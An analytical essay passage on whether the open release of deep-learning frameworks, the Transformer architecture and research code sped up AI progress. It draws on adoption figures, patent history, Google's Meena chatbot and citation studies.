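By June 2022, 62 per cent of the public implementations listed by Papers with Code, a site that links papers to their code, used PyTorch. TensorFlow had 7 per cent and JAX 1 per cent. Programmers in general were slower to switch to PyTorch. In a 2023 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 8.41 per cent of developers used TensorFlow and 7.89 per cent used PyTorch, according to *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025). On Kaggle, which hosts data-science contests,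 PyTorch overtook TensorFlow in late 2023, according to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025).

The newest figures come from PyTorch's backers. Meta's *How PyTorch unlocks AI research and productization at scale* (2025) reports that PyTorch is used for 63 per cent of model training and 70 per cent of research implementations. According to the PyTorch Foundation's 2024 review, the 63 per cent figure comes from a report by the Linux Foundation, which has owned the project since 2022.

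Market shares show how easily researchers could replace a framework, but not whether research went faster. Within about two years of PyTorch's release, a large part of the field had left TensorFlow, a well-funded product it had only recently adopted. Switching was easy partly because both frameworks used Python and the same Nvidia libraries, and partly because anyone could try either for free.

### What users say

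The most direct evidence on how frameworks changed research comes from *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (Langenkamp and Yue, 2022), which draws on interviews with 23 people who build or study AI systems. All of them described open-source tools as crucial to their work. In a summary of the research, Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell group the effects under standardisation, experimentation and communities.

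People standardised on a few tools and kinds of model. In 2016 at least five frameworks were in wide use, but all the interviewees used PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX. When most people use the same framework, a researcher can run another group's program without learning a new system. Interviewees said they turned to PyTorch because TensorFlow's original graphs were hard to learn.

PyTorch Lightning, an add-on, helps with experimentation by summarising a network's weights, which saves hours of debugging. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell suggest that line-by-line execution also let researchers conceive of architectures such as Tree-LSTMs, which process a sentence along the branches of its grammatical structure. This requires a different network for every sentence, which is awkward to express as a fixed graph. But Torch had offered line-by-line programming for years before PyTorch, so the credit for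 this example belongs to that style of programming in general.

User communities brought the projects people as well as code. Users answered one another's questions, wrote tutorials and reported faults, and the researchers heard of several who became major contributors and then got jobs at the company behind the project. Chintala recalls reading practically everything that users posted in PyTorch's first two years, including about 500 GitHub notifications a day towards the end, and using the complaints to decide what to fix.

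Facebook's engineers reported larger time savings. According to the company's 2021 account, training and tuning one of Instagram's biggest recommendation models took months before PyTorch and weeks or even days afterward. The time needed to put certain video effects on phones fell from as much as three days to minutes. These are promotional claims, and the teams changed other things at the same time. Facebook was also mostly moving from Caffe2, its own open-source framework, so the comparison is relevant to PyTorch's design but not to whether publishing it helped.

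The interviews have a similar weakness. People who say that PyTorch is crucial to their work show only that they need a framework. A Google engineer would have found TensorFlow just as crucial if Google had never released it. All 23 interviewees had also chosen open tools, so none could describe working with a good private framework, and the interviews missed people who gave up on AI because the tools were too difficult. Testimony can still help explain how a framework saves time, but researchers need comparisons to estimate how much its release mattered. Others have since made such comparisons using TensorFlow's effect on companies' market value and PyTorch's change of governance.

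### If TensorFlow alone had stayed private

Losing TensorFlow would probably have been only an inconvenience for most academic researchers. *A Tour of TensorFlow* (Goldsborough, 2016), written less than a year after TensorFlow's release, compares it with Theano, Torch and Caffe, all of which were free to use. A small team built PyTorch within months, taking its main ideas from Torch, Chainer and Autograd. Even if TensorFlow's absence had left a gap in 2015, researchers would have had PyTorch, a better tool for their purposes, by early 2017.

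Companies that wanted to put networks into products would have lost more, because they needed TensorFlow's tools for servers and phones, which PyTorch did not match for several years. So would everyone who wanted to build on Google's research. Google published its code for the Transformer and BERT in TensorFlow. If it had still been using DistBelief, it could have published the papers, but outsiders could not have run the code. Hugging Face needed Google's code and weights to convert BERT to PyTorch as quickly as it did.

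Keeping TensorFlow private would probably have delayed academic research in general by some months at most, and research that followed Google's closely by rather more. This is a judgement based on the order of events, since nobody has measured the effect.

### If every framework had been private

The cost would have been of another order if Theano, Torch and the rest had been private too. One way to estimate it is to ask what it would cost to write the software again. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou did this for all widely used open-source software in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024). *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) explains their method. They counted the lines of code in each package, estimated how many hours it would take to write them from scratch, and multiplied the hours by programmers' wages. If package *i* costs *cᵢ* to write and *nᵢ* firms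 use it, they were in effect comparing two sums:

cost of writing everything once = Σ *cᵢ*

cost if every firm writes its own = Σ *nᵢcᵢ*

The first estimate came to 4.15 billion dollars, with a range of about 1.2 to 6.2 billion depending on the assumptions. The second came to 8.8 trillion, about 2,100 times as much. The abstract, quoted in Willison (2025), also estimates that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software without open source. Nagle explains in *Questioning the value of open source software* that the smaller figure applies if the packages disappeared once and programmers rewrote and shared them, and the larger if open source did not exist at all. This is similar to the difference between keeping one release closed and keeping the whole field closed.

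As a made-up example, suppose a framework takes 60 person-years to write, at 200,000 dollars per person-year. Writing a replacement would cost 12 million dollars, and if 500 groups each had to write their own, the total would be 6 billion. A leading company could easily pay 12 million, but a university group with five programmers would need twelve years to write one.

The group would never do it, which is the main problem with the larger figure. Many users would buy a commercial product, share one privately or go without. The commercial program MATLAB had offered neural network tools since the early 1990s, and somebody would surely have sold a better one. The 8.8 trillion is therefore best read as an upper limit on what users would spend. It is a poor guide to how much research they would lose, because projects that nobody attempts involve no spending.

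Replacement cost also leaves out maintenance. The PyTorch Foundation (2026) reports that automated testing of PyTorch alone costs more than 1.5 million dollars a month. Meta and Amazon's cloud business pay the largest shares. A private framework would need less testing, since it would have fewer users and run on fewer kinds of chip, but each owner would have to pay for it alone. Langenkamp tried to compare costs and benefits directly in the thesis behind the interview study (2022) and estimated at least 100 dollars of economic value for every dollar invested in open machine-learning software. That figure too measures value to the economy and cannot be converted into months of research.

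Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimate the cost of writing code whose design is already known. The most important thing this omits is how much each framework's design drew on earlier ones. PyTorch's developers knew what to build because they had used Torch, Chainer and Autograd, and Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that TensorFlow's programming model is close to Theano's. If all of these had been private, each company would have had to discover the good designs itself. Google took about four years to replace DistBelief, its first attempt, even though Theano was public. Shared frameworks also let one group run, check and modify another's work, which equally good private frameworks would not.

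I therefore expect that if all the frameworks had stayed private, the richest laboratories would have been slowed by perhaps a year or two, and smaller groups by much more. Many university groups would have gone back to writing low-level code, as Krizhevsky did, or moved to other research topics.

 Nothing in the record fixes those numbers more tightly.

### Did shared tools narrow research?

Some critics think that popular frameworks held back ideas that did not suit them. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost out for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications involved. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned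 LISP and Prolog, languages that suited logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to program.

Hooker worries that neural networks now have the advantage their rivals once had, because chips and frameworks suit conventional networks so well that anything else is hard to try. Barham and Isard, who had both helped to build TensorFlow, describe running into this problem in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019). They were working with capsule networks, an alternative to ordinary convolutional networks that keeps better track of how the parts of an object are arranged. According to a blog summary of the paper (2019), neither TensorFlow nor PyTorch had a fast kernel for the new operations. The easiest solution was to build them from existing kernels, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary. Tools that generate kernels automatically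 could help with small pieces of code, but the kernels they produced were often slow.

*The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) measured a related problem, how well frameworks work on chips other than the usual ones. The study ran the frameworks' own tests for 63 to 65 functions from each of three frameworks on an Nvidia GPU and a Google TPU. On the TPU, 44 per cent of the PyTorch functions failed at least some tests, as did 22 per cent of the TensorFlow functions on the GPU. More than four-fifths of the PyTorch functions that ran on both chips were at least ten times slower on the TPU.

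These slowdowns exaggerate how hard it is to train a normal network. The worst case was a sorting function that took about 6,000 times as long, whereas two-dimensional convolution, the main operation in AlexNet, took only about one and a half times as long. The contrast still supports Hooker's point, because the mainstream operation lost far less speed than the unusual one when moved between chips. JAX did much better, with failure rates of 2 per cent on the GPU and 3 per cent on the TPU, so an open framework does not have to tie its users to one kind of chip.

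Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell describe a milder form of the same pressure. A PyTorch user with a problem can usually find the answer with one web search. By contrast, they found it hard to install or get help with Fast Downward, the leading open tool for automated planning, an older branch of AI. A student choosing a field might reasonably prefer the one with working software and more jobs.

Defenders of the common tools reply that concentration has benefits. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that the hardware lottery can speed up progress by directing effort to methods that work on existing machines, as it did when GPUs made AlexNet possible. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can also influence hardware by writing software that creates a market for new designs. The frameworks' own history offers some support. Researchers who disliked static graphs had a popular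 alternative within about two years, and those who needed derivatives of derivatives got JAX.

Neither side can show what the neglected ideas would have achieved with equal support, as Hooker admits. The criticism is a stronger argument for making frameworks more flexible than for keeping them private. Private frameworks would have run on the same chips, and their owners would have had fewer people to write kernels for unusual operations. DistBelief, the best-documented private framework of the period, was harder to adapt to new ideas than the open one that replaced it.

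## The historical record of attention research

Groups researching attention built on one another's publications. A university team introduced attention for translation in 2014, researchers at Google built the Transformer around it in 2017, and OpenAI used the Transformer for the first GPT in 2018. Google also developed the idea privately and had a working chatbot almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is some evidence of how a single owner would have used it.

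### Attention for translation

In 2014 several groups were building translation programs out of two recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time. After each word it updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, using the new word *xₜ* and the previous state:

*hₜ* = *f*(*xₜ*, *hₜ₋₁*)

One network, the encoder, read the English sentence, and another, the decoder, wrote the French sentence from the encoder's final state. That state had the same length however long the sentence was, so details of long sentences were lost. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) gives an example in which an English sentence bases a doctor's right to admit patients to hospital on his status as a health worker, but the network's French translation bases it on the state of his health.

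Their solution was to keep the encoder's state for every word and let the decoder combine those states afresh each time it wrote a word. Before writing word *i*, the decoder compares its own latest state with each encoder state *hⱼ*, and a small neural network gives the pair a score *eᵢⱼ*. An operation called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the decoder works from the weighted average *cᵢ*:

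*αᵢⱼ* = exp(*eᵢⱼ*) / Σₖ exp(*eᵢₖ*)

*cᵢ* = Σⱼ *αᵢⱼhⱼ*

The training data doesn't mark which English word corresponds to which French one. The network learns this during training, which adjusts the scoring network along with the rest of the model. When it translated "European Economic Area", it put most weight on "Area" while writing "zone", then moved back to "Economic" and then to "European".

Bahdanau and his co-authors trained networks with and without attention on the same 348 million words of public text, for about five days each. They compared the networks by BLEU, which scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. Attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75, and the network with attention did no worse on sentences of 50 words than on short ones. Moses, an older system assembled from separately tuned parts, scored higher,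 at 33.30. But on sentences containing only words from the network's 30,000-word vocabulary, a version with attention and longer training beat Moses by 36.15 to 35.63.

The Montreal group released its code, and companies quickly adopted attention. Google's researchers had published one of the 2014 networks with the long-sentence problem. According to slides on Google's translation research from IWSLT (2017), a workshop on spoken-language translation, attention removed that problem. By 2016, about two years after Montreal improved on Google's published work, Google, Baidu and the translation company Systran all had large systems that combined recurrent networks with attention.

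### How the Transformer works

Recurrent networks remained slow to train, and *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented a model that did not use them. The Japan Times (2023) traces the project to a lunchtime conversation at Google, followed by five months of experiments. At a 2024 panel hosted by Nvidia, Llion Jones, one of the eight authors, recalled that the team removed parts of the model to see how much worse it would get and was surprised when it started to improve.

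In the Transformer, each word attends to the other words of its own sentence. The network multiplies the numbers that represent a word by three sets of learned weights, which gives the word a query, a key and a value. The better one word's query matches another word's key, the more of that other word's value goes into the first word's new representation. For a whole sentence, the calculation is:

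Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* are tables with one row per word, and *d* is the number of numbers in each query and key. *QK*ᵀ contains a score for every pair of words, found by multiplying the matching numbers in a query and a key and adding the results.

This example uses the sentence "the cat sleeps", with *d* = 4 and a query of (1, 1, 1, 1) for "sleeps". The keys and values below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

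| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ √4 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| cat | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| sleeps | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |

Softmax computes the weights by dividing exp(0) = 1, exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(1) ≈ 2.72 by their sum. The new representation of "sleeps" is the weighted average of the values, about (6.7, 2.4), so it contains mostly information about the cat. Without the division by √*d*, the weight of "cat" would be 0.87. Without it, longer queries and keys would also make the scores even larger, and softmax would give nearly all the weight to one word. Small changes in the scores would then hardly alter the output, so training would stall, much as it did with the flat curves that ReLU replaced in AlexNet.

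The standard Transformer runs eight of these calculations side by side, each with its own learned weights. It has six layers in the encoder and six in the decoder. A version with one large calculation per layer instead of eight smaller ones scored 0.9 BLEU points lower. Attention by itself does not account for word order, so the model adds a pattern of numbers to each word to mark its position.

### Why it trains in parallel

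A recurrent network needs its state after one word before it can calculate its state after the next. A 50-word sentence therefore takes 50 sequential steps, however many multiplications the GPU can do at once. In the Transformer, the new representation of one word does not depend on the new representations of other words in the same layer, so the GPU can calculate all of them together as a few large matrix multiplications.

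During training, the decoder can also predict all its words at once, because the correct translation is already available. For each prediction, the program must give zero weight to the words that come later. When the trained network translates a new sentence, it still has to write one word at a time.

For short sentences, the Transformer also needs less arithmetic. With *n* words and *d* numbers per word, attention takes roughly *n*²*d* operations per layer and a recurrent layer takes *nd*². For 50 words and 512 numbers per word, attention takes about 1.3 million operations and a recurrent layer 13.1 million. The advantage disappears once the text is longer than 512 words. Noam Shazeer, who helped design the Transformer, gives another reason for its speed in *AI Transformed*, an interview in The Batch. Chips do arithmetic quickly but move data slowly. A program that multiplies one word's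 numbers by a table of weights spends 99 per cent of its time fetching the weights from memory. Handling the whole sentence at once lets the program use the weights many times per fetch.

### Translation scores and training cost

Vaswani and his co-authors estimated the number of operations used in training by multiplying training time, the number of GPUs and each GPU's speed. The table gives these estimates in units of 10¹⁸ operations. An ensemble combines several separately trained networks.

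| System | English–German BLEU | Cost | English–French BLEU | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (recurrent, with attention) | 24.6 | 23 | 39.92 | 140 |
| ConvS2S (convolutional, with attention) | 25.16 | 9.6 | 40.46 | 150 |
| MoE (recurrent, with specialised subnetworks) | 26.03 | 20 | 40.56 | 120 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 77 | 41.29 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
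| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 23 | 41.8 | 23 |

The base version of the Transformer trained in 12 hours on eight GPUs and beat every earlier system at English-to-German translation, with about a third of the training computation of the least demanding one. On English-to-French, only the big version, which trained for three and a half days, set a record, and that record was for single models. In the paper that Vaswani and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, its French score is 41.1, slightly behind the best ensemble.

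Most of the Transformer's other parts also came from published work. Attention came from Montreal, dropout and a method for stabilising layers from Toronto, the shortcuts between layers from Microsoft, and a method for splitting rare words into pieces from Edinburgh. The training sentences were public too. If those groups had kept their work private, Google would have had to develop all of this itself before it could build the Transformer. This reliance on earlier work is more relevant to the effect of closing the whole field than anything that happened after the paper appeared.

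### What Google released, and what it patented

The Transformer paper appeared online on 12 June 2017, and the code followed a week later. Kaiser (2017), in *Accelerating Deep Learning Research with the Tensor2Tensor Library*, announced an open-source package with the Transformer, several other models, scripts to prepare public datasets and settings that had worked well at Google. Users could replace one part, such as the dataset or the architecture, without rewriting the rest. A small Transformer scored 24.9 on German translation after one day on one GPU, while GNMT had needed a day on 96 GPUs to reach 24.6. Kaiser's team took a few days to adapt the Transformer to analyse the grammar of English sentences, and within a week the model came within half a point of the best comparable system.

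Ecosyste.ms lists the package, usually called tensor2tensor, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Google did not release trained weights with the paper, though it later did for BERT.

Google filed its first patent application for the Transformer on 23 May 2017, twenty days before *Attention Is All You Need* came out. *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020) is the second US patent to result from that application, and it lists the paper's eight authors as the inventors. Its abstract describes a system with an encoder. GPT and most later language models have only a decoder, so the patent may not cover them. Google applied separately for a patent on the decoder-only design, *Attention-Based Decoder-Only Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Goodrich, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020).

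Google appears never to have enforced the Transformer patent in court. Stanford Law School's *Google LLC*, a page in a database of American patent suits, lists 81 cases in which others accused Google of infringement and only one in which Google accused someone else, the speaker maker Sonos. AI patent suits are rare in general. According to Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn't Started—But It's Coming Fast* (2026), the US granted more than 32,000 patents in the relevant class in 2025, but owners filed only 53 suits over such patents that year.

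That could change. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reports that a Texas company with its own attention patents has sued Anthropic for infringing them. Google still values its portfolio. In *How the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office can help America*, its general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), described the company as the leader in patented generative AI, with some of the field's seminal inventions. Court records also leave out private licences and threats, but if Google used either, they did not stop its main rivals from building Transformers for years. Companies that used Google's own code also had some protection, because the Apache licence covers any of a contributor's patents that using the contributed code would otherwise infringe.

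Seeking a patent also limited how long Google could have kept the design secret. The patent office published one of Google's applications in November 2018. If Google had withheld the paper but sought the patent on the same schedule, its rivals could have read about the architecture then, 17 months later than they did. To keep it secret for longer, Google would have had to delay the application's publication or give up the patent.

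### Who used it outside Google, and how soon

OpenAI was already training networks to predict text when the Transformer paper came out. In April 2017, Alec Radford and two colleagues had published a recurrent network trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, recalled in a 2023 interview that the team saw the Transformer's advantage the day after the paper appeared and switched right away. Radford told Wired the same year that after the switch he made more progress in two weeks than in the previous two years.

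OpenAI released GPT on 11 June 2018, one day short of a year after the Transformer paper. It had 117 million weights and learned from about 7,000 unpublished books. Radford and his co-authors used a Transformer without an encoder, a design they took from a second Google paper, published in January 2018. Google later named the seven researchers who wrote that paper in its patent application for the decoder-only design. When Radford's team replaced the Transformer with a recurrent network, the average score across their language tasks fell by 5.6 points.

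That test is better evidence than either recollection. It suggests that OpenAI could still have published a weaker GPT in 2018 if Google had withheld only the Transformer, because OpenAI had the idea of pre-training on plain text and a recurrent network to try it on. Its models would probably have fallen further short in later years, when OpenAI made them much larger, because a recurrent network makes poor use of extra chips. Rival designs without recurrence were also appearing in 2016 and 2017, which would have limited the delay.

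Other researchers also took up the Transformer quickly. In November 2017, researchers at the University of Hong Kong and the software company Salesforce published a version that generated all the words of a translation at once, which was close to a goal stated in the conclusion of Google's paper. In April 2018, Alexander Rush of Harvard published *The Annotated Transformer*, which reproduces the paper alongside working PyTorch code.

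### More researchers and more competitors

Publication could have sped up progress by letting more people improve the idea. The best example is from 2018, when OpenAI combined Google's architecture with pre-training and Google built on the result in BERT four months later. Shazeer, one of the architecture's inventors, says in *AI Transformed* that he was "very pleasantly surprised" that one expensively trained Transformer could cheaply solve all sorts of problems. So he had not foreseen the architecture's most important use, which outsiders helped to find. Google might have found it anyway through ELMo and ULMFiT.

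Publication could also have brought in more competitors and more money. When asked in the same interview where ever larger models would lead, Shazeer cited OpenAI's published results, which showed no sign that the gains were levelling off. He put the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 3 × 10²³ operations, about 13,000 times as many as the big Transformer of 2017 needed. A company is more likely to pay for such an increase if a rival has shown that the previous increase worked.

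Some of the new competitors were the inventors themselves. By the 2024 panel, most of the paper's eight authors had founded AI companies, including Cohere, Character.AI and Sakana AI. Two of the eight had worked on the paper while at Google but had left by the time it appeared. Publication left former employees free to use the design. If Google had kept it private, they would still have remembered it, but they could not safely have founded companies on a trade secret.

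However, investment can rise faster than progress. Several companies that each train a similar model together spend several times as much as one company would, and they may learn little more. The case for competition is strongest if a single owner would have been slow to build large models or to let people use them.

### Meena, and what a single owner would have done

Google had already built a large chatbot by 2020. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) presented Meena, which had 2.6 billion weights and was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. It used the Evolved Transformer, a variant of the Transformer that Google had found by automated search. According to *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020), Meena had 1.7 times the capacity of GPT-2, OpenAI's largest model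 at the time, and was trained on 8.5 times as much data.

The researchers asked paid judges whether each of Meena's replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. "I don't know" makes sense as an answer to most questions but is not specific. Meena's average across the two measures was 79%, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best of the other chatbots. Across versions of Meena, this score correlated strongly with how well the model predicted text, so the team had good reason to think that a larger model would converse better.

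Google described all this in January 2020 but did not release a public demo, citing concerns about safety and bias. It said it might release the weights in the coming months, but never did. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that employees chatted with Meena over lunch during the pandemic (Patel, *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*). He said Google judged chatbots by the standards of a search engine, and they got too many facts wrong and sometimes gave offensive replies. The company had not appreciated, he said, how useful they could be for tasks a search engine doesn't do, such as drafting a letter or summarising a text. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023.

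The example of Meena suggests that Google alone would have continued to improve the Transformer but held back the products. Holding back products also slows research, because it delays the revenue that pays for larger models and the discovery of what people want from them. The Patel interview suggests that Google would have scaled its models more slowly too. Shazeer says that Google Brain, where he worked, gave every researcher an equal credit for chips, which they could pool. He thinks this encouraged people to drop ideas that weren't working. But a very large training run would have required many of them to give up their own experiments, so the arrangement seems better suited to producing many variants of the Transformer than one enormous model.

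But Google built Meena while other labs were sharing their work, so the project is an imperfect guide to what a company that alone had the Transformer would have done. Meena's researchers measured it against DialoGPT, a chatbot whose weights Microsoft had released, and ran that chatbot with code adapted from Hugging Face's. They thanked Sutskever, at OpenAI, for comments on a draft. If Google alone had had the Transformer, it would have had fewer outside results to learn from and less reason to hurry. It would also have had less reason to fear that rivals would profit from whatever it released, which might have made it more willing to release its work. A start-up that alone had the Transformer might have released a chatbot much sooner because, unlike Google, it would have had no search business to protect.

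### What Google's researchers and leaders say now

In the same interview, in February 2025, Patel asked whether Google should have kept the Transformer to itself, since it had helped competitors so much. Shazeer said that Google probably needed to see the size of the opportunity, which is often visible in what other companies are doing. He said that the benefits of AI were far from a "fixed pie" and that it was nice that the Transformer had "got around". He also thanked God that Google was doing well, and said that it now publishes a little less. Dean described a range of choices, from publishing immediately to putting an idea into a product and never publishing it. Google had released some of its phone camera software before publishing the research behind it.

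Shazeer's remark about opportunity supports the argument from competition, since he suggests that Google learned what its invention was worth by watching others use it. Later comments from Google's leaders are less consistent. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said in October 2025 that without ChatGPT Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later. In December Sergey Brin, a co-founder, said at Stanford that Google had invested too little after the Transformer paper and had been too scared to release chatbots that say dumb things. If Pichai is right, competition brought the public release forward by only a few months. Brin's account implies a longer delay, which fits better with the gap of nearly three years between Meena and ChatGPT.

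Like the framework users, these people have not seen what would have happened without open release, and they are judging with hindsight. They also have interests at stake. Shazeer left Google, co-founded Character.AI on the published architecture and rejoined Google in 2024, so he has benefited from publication both outside Google and within it. Executives who want to recruit researchers have little to gain by telling them that publishing the company's best-known paper was a mistake. Whether Google regrets publishing mainly concerns its market share, and the company could have lost by publishing even if the field as a whole moved much faster.

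Memories of what the inventors expected differ too. According to the Japan Times article, they wrote up their results without realising the magnitude of the discovery. At the Nvidia panel, Aidan Gomez, another author, said the ambition to handle every type of data "was there on day zero". The documents from 2017 fall between these two accounts. The paper's conclusion describes plans to extend the Transformer to images, audio and video, but Kaiser's announcement that June was mainly about the software library and introduced the Transformer as one of several models included in it. Google applied for a patent on the design and gave the code away within a month. It seems to have believed it was publishing an excellent translation system, so its decision is a poor guide to what a laboratory would do with a discovery whose value it already understood.

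## Statistical studies of code, framework and model releases

The people Langenkamp and Yue interviewed about frameworks all used open tools, so their progress could not be compared with that of similar researchers without such tools. Statistical studies try to supply that comparison using records of citations, job skills, share prices and changes to published programs. The weakest designs compare papers with shared code to papers without it. Stronger designs use sudden events, such as the launch of TensorFlow, whose timing most of the people affected had no say in.

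### Papers with code and papers without

Zhou, Brunke and colleagues (2023), in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, measured the share of papers with public code at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It rose from 27.6 per cent in 2016 to more than 60 per cent from 2019 onwards. The share rose most in 2019, when NeurIPS introduced a checklist that encouraged authors to submit code. At the leading conferences on robotics and control theory, which did not ask for code, the shares in 2021 were only about 5 and 2.6 per cent respectively.

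Papers with code also tended to be cited more. In each year from 2016 to 2021, the median NeurIPS paper with code had at least as many citations as the median paper without. The most-cited 1 per cent of papers from 2016 to 2020 consistently came with code. Zhou and colleagues add that citations of highly cited papers with code were still growing quickly six years after publication. However, they collected citation counts in August 2022, so the six-year-old papers in their data are from 2016 and the one-year-old papers are from 2021. Sharing code was much rarer in 2016, and the researchers who did it then may have been an unusual group.

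Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, conducted the newest and largest count, covering 55,377 papers from five machine learning and computer vision conferences between 2021 and 2025. Papers with code had, on average, more than twice as many citations as those without. The researchers call this a correlation and do not claim that the code caused it.

The two studies report different rates of code sharing because Zhou and colleagues looked for links, while Hicsonmez and colleagues checked where the links led. Hicsonmez's team had a language model pick out the most likely code link in each paper, downloaded the contents and had the language model inspect them. Of 2,334 NeurIPS papers in 2021, 1,544 had a likely link. The download worked for 1,121 of them, and 897, or 38 per cent of all the papers, had code for training or testing the paper's model. Some links had probably stopped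 working since 2021, and other repositories held little more than a note that the code was coming soon.

Sharing may also have passed its peak. Hicsonmez and colleagues report a decline in 2025, and their yearly figures show that the drop was mainly in training code. At the four conferences that meet every year, the share of papers with training code fell from 45 to 40 per cent, while the share with training or test code barely changed, from 48.4 to 47.8 per cent. Other people can check a result with test code, but they usually need the training code to change the method and try again.

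### Why better papers could produce the same pattern

Papers with code can average more citations than papers without it even if sharing code has no effect. Suppose that a conference accepts 100 strong papers, which average 60 citations each, and 100 weaker ones, which average 20. Researchers share code for 70 of the strong papers and 30 of the weaker ones, and this doesn't change how often any paper is cited. The papers with code then average 48 citations and those without average 32, a gap of 50 per cent. Statisticians call this selection bias, since the gap arises because more of the papers with code were strong to begin with.

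There are many reasons to expect such differences. Teams that are confident in their work have less to fear from people inspecting it, and well-funded teams have time to tidy their code. Some theoretical papers have no code to share and may attract fewer citations than papers on practical methods. Authors who publish code may also promote their papers more.

Frachtenberg (2022), in *Research artifacts and citations in computer systems papers*, found several signs of selection in 2,439 papers on subjects such as operating systems and data storage, from 56 conferences held in 2017. About 30 per cent of the papers came with code or data, or a promise of it. The share was 39 per cent among award-winning papers and 27 per cent among the rest. Papers that shared material also tended to appear at more competitive conferences and to have a free copy online sooner.

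After three and a half years, the papers with shared material had about 75 per cent more citations than those without. The gap shrank to 34 per cent when Frachtenberg allowed for differences between the conferences, papers and authors, so the differences he could measure accounted for more than half of it. The rest could come from sharing itself or from qualities he could not measure, such as how useful the idea was. He also found that most of the code repositories had no new changes, copies or reported problems after the papers came out. People can read and reuse code without leaving such traces, but widespread reuse would normally leave some.

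In other fields, the citation advantage of sharing code can disappear. Colavizza, Cadwallader and colleagues (2024), in *An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints*, studied about 122,000 articles, most of them biomedical. They allowed for the year, the field, the number of authors and their earlier publication records. Articles first posted as preprints (free drafts released before formal publication) had about 20 per cent more citations, and those with data in a public repository had about 4 per cent more. They found no significant advantage for sharing code. That may be because code in biomedicine is often a script for analysing one dataset, whereas in machine learning it can be the invention itself.

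The table compares the estimates. Its last row is about the use of public data rather than code sharing. It comes from *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019), a review of 500 papers from a medical-imaging conference.

| Study | Field | What was open | Extra citations | Allowance for other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hicsonmez and colleagues | Machine learning and vision | Code | More than 100% | None |
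| Frachtenberg | Computer systems | Code or data | 75% | None |
| Frachtenberg | Computer systems | Code or data | 34% | Conference, paper and authors |
| Colavizza and colleagues | Mostly biomedicine | Code | No significant gain | Field, year, authors' records and others |
| *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* | Medical imaging | Data used in the paper | 61% a year | None for authors' reputation |

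Comparing a paper's citations before and after its code is released can be a better test than simply comparing papers. According to *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference, Goyal and colleagues (2023) matched similar papers and estimated that citations rose by about 20 per cent after authors created a public repository. But authors may publish their code just when a paper is attracting interest. At the Brazilian conference, *Eleven Years of BRACIS* found no reliable advantage for openness after removing one or two extremely popular papers on Portuguese.

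In AI, publishing code probably does cause some of the citation advantage, because papers alone are often not enough to rebuild a method. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe Edward Raff's attempt to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the original code. He succeeded with 63.5 per cent of them, and with 85 per cent of those whose authors helped him. Published code might have saved a great deal of time on the rest. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) used the same set of papers and found higher citation rates for those he could reproduce and for those with public code. The higher rate for reproducible papers also fits the selection explanation, since careful authors who write clearly are likely to attract citations whether or not they share code.

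Proof that sharing code increases citations would not prove that research went faster. Hicsonmez and colleagues know researchers who refuse to compare their work with any paper that lacks code. This shifts citations from papers without code to papers with it, and the field as a whole may gain nothing. If everyone shared code, that advantage would disappear, although everyone would have more code to use.

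An average over thousands of papers is also a poor guide to releases as unusual as BERT or TensorFlow. When authors credit earlier code in their own repositories, about 82 per cent of the credits go to the most popular fifth of the credited repositories. A few published programs therefore help a great many people while most help very few, and an average effect of 20 or 30 per cent could hide that difference.

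### LLaMA and open model weights

An event study avoids part of the selection problem by following the same people before and after a particular date. One such study combined AI publication records with GitHub activity and found that after Meta released its language model LLaMA, research-related activity increased significantly among people who worked on language models. These researchers did not choose the release date, so their talent or working habits cannot easily explain a sudden change.

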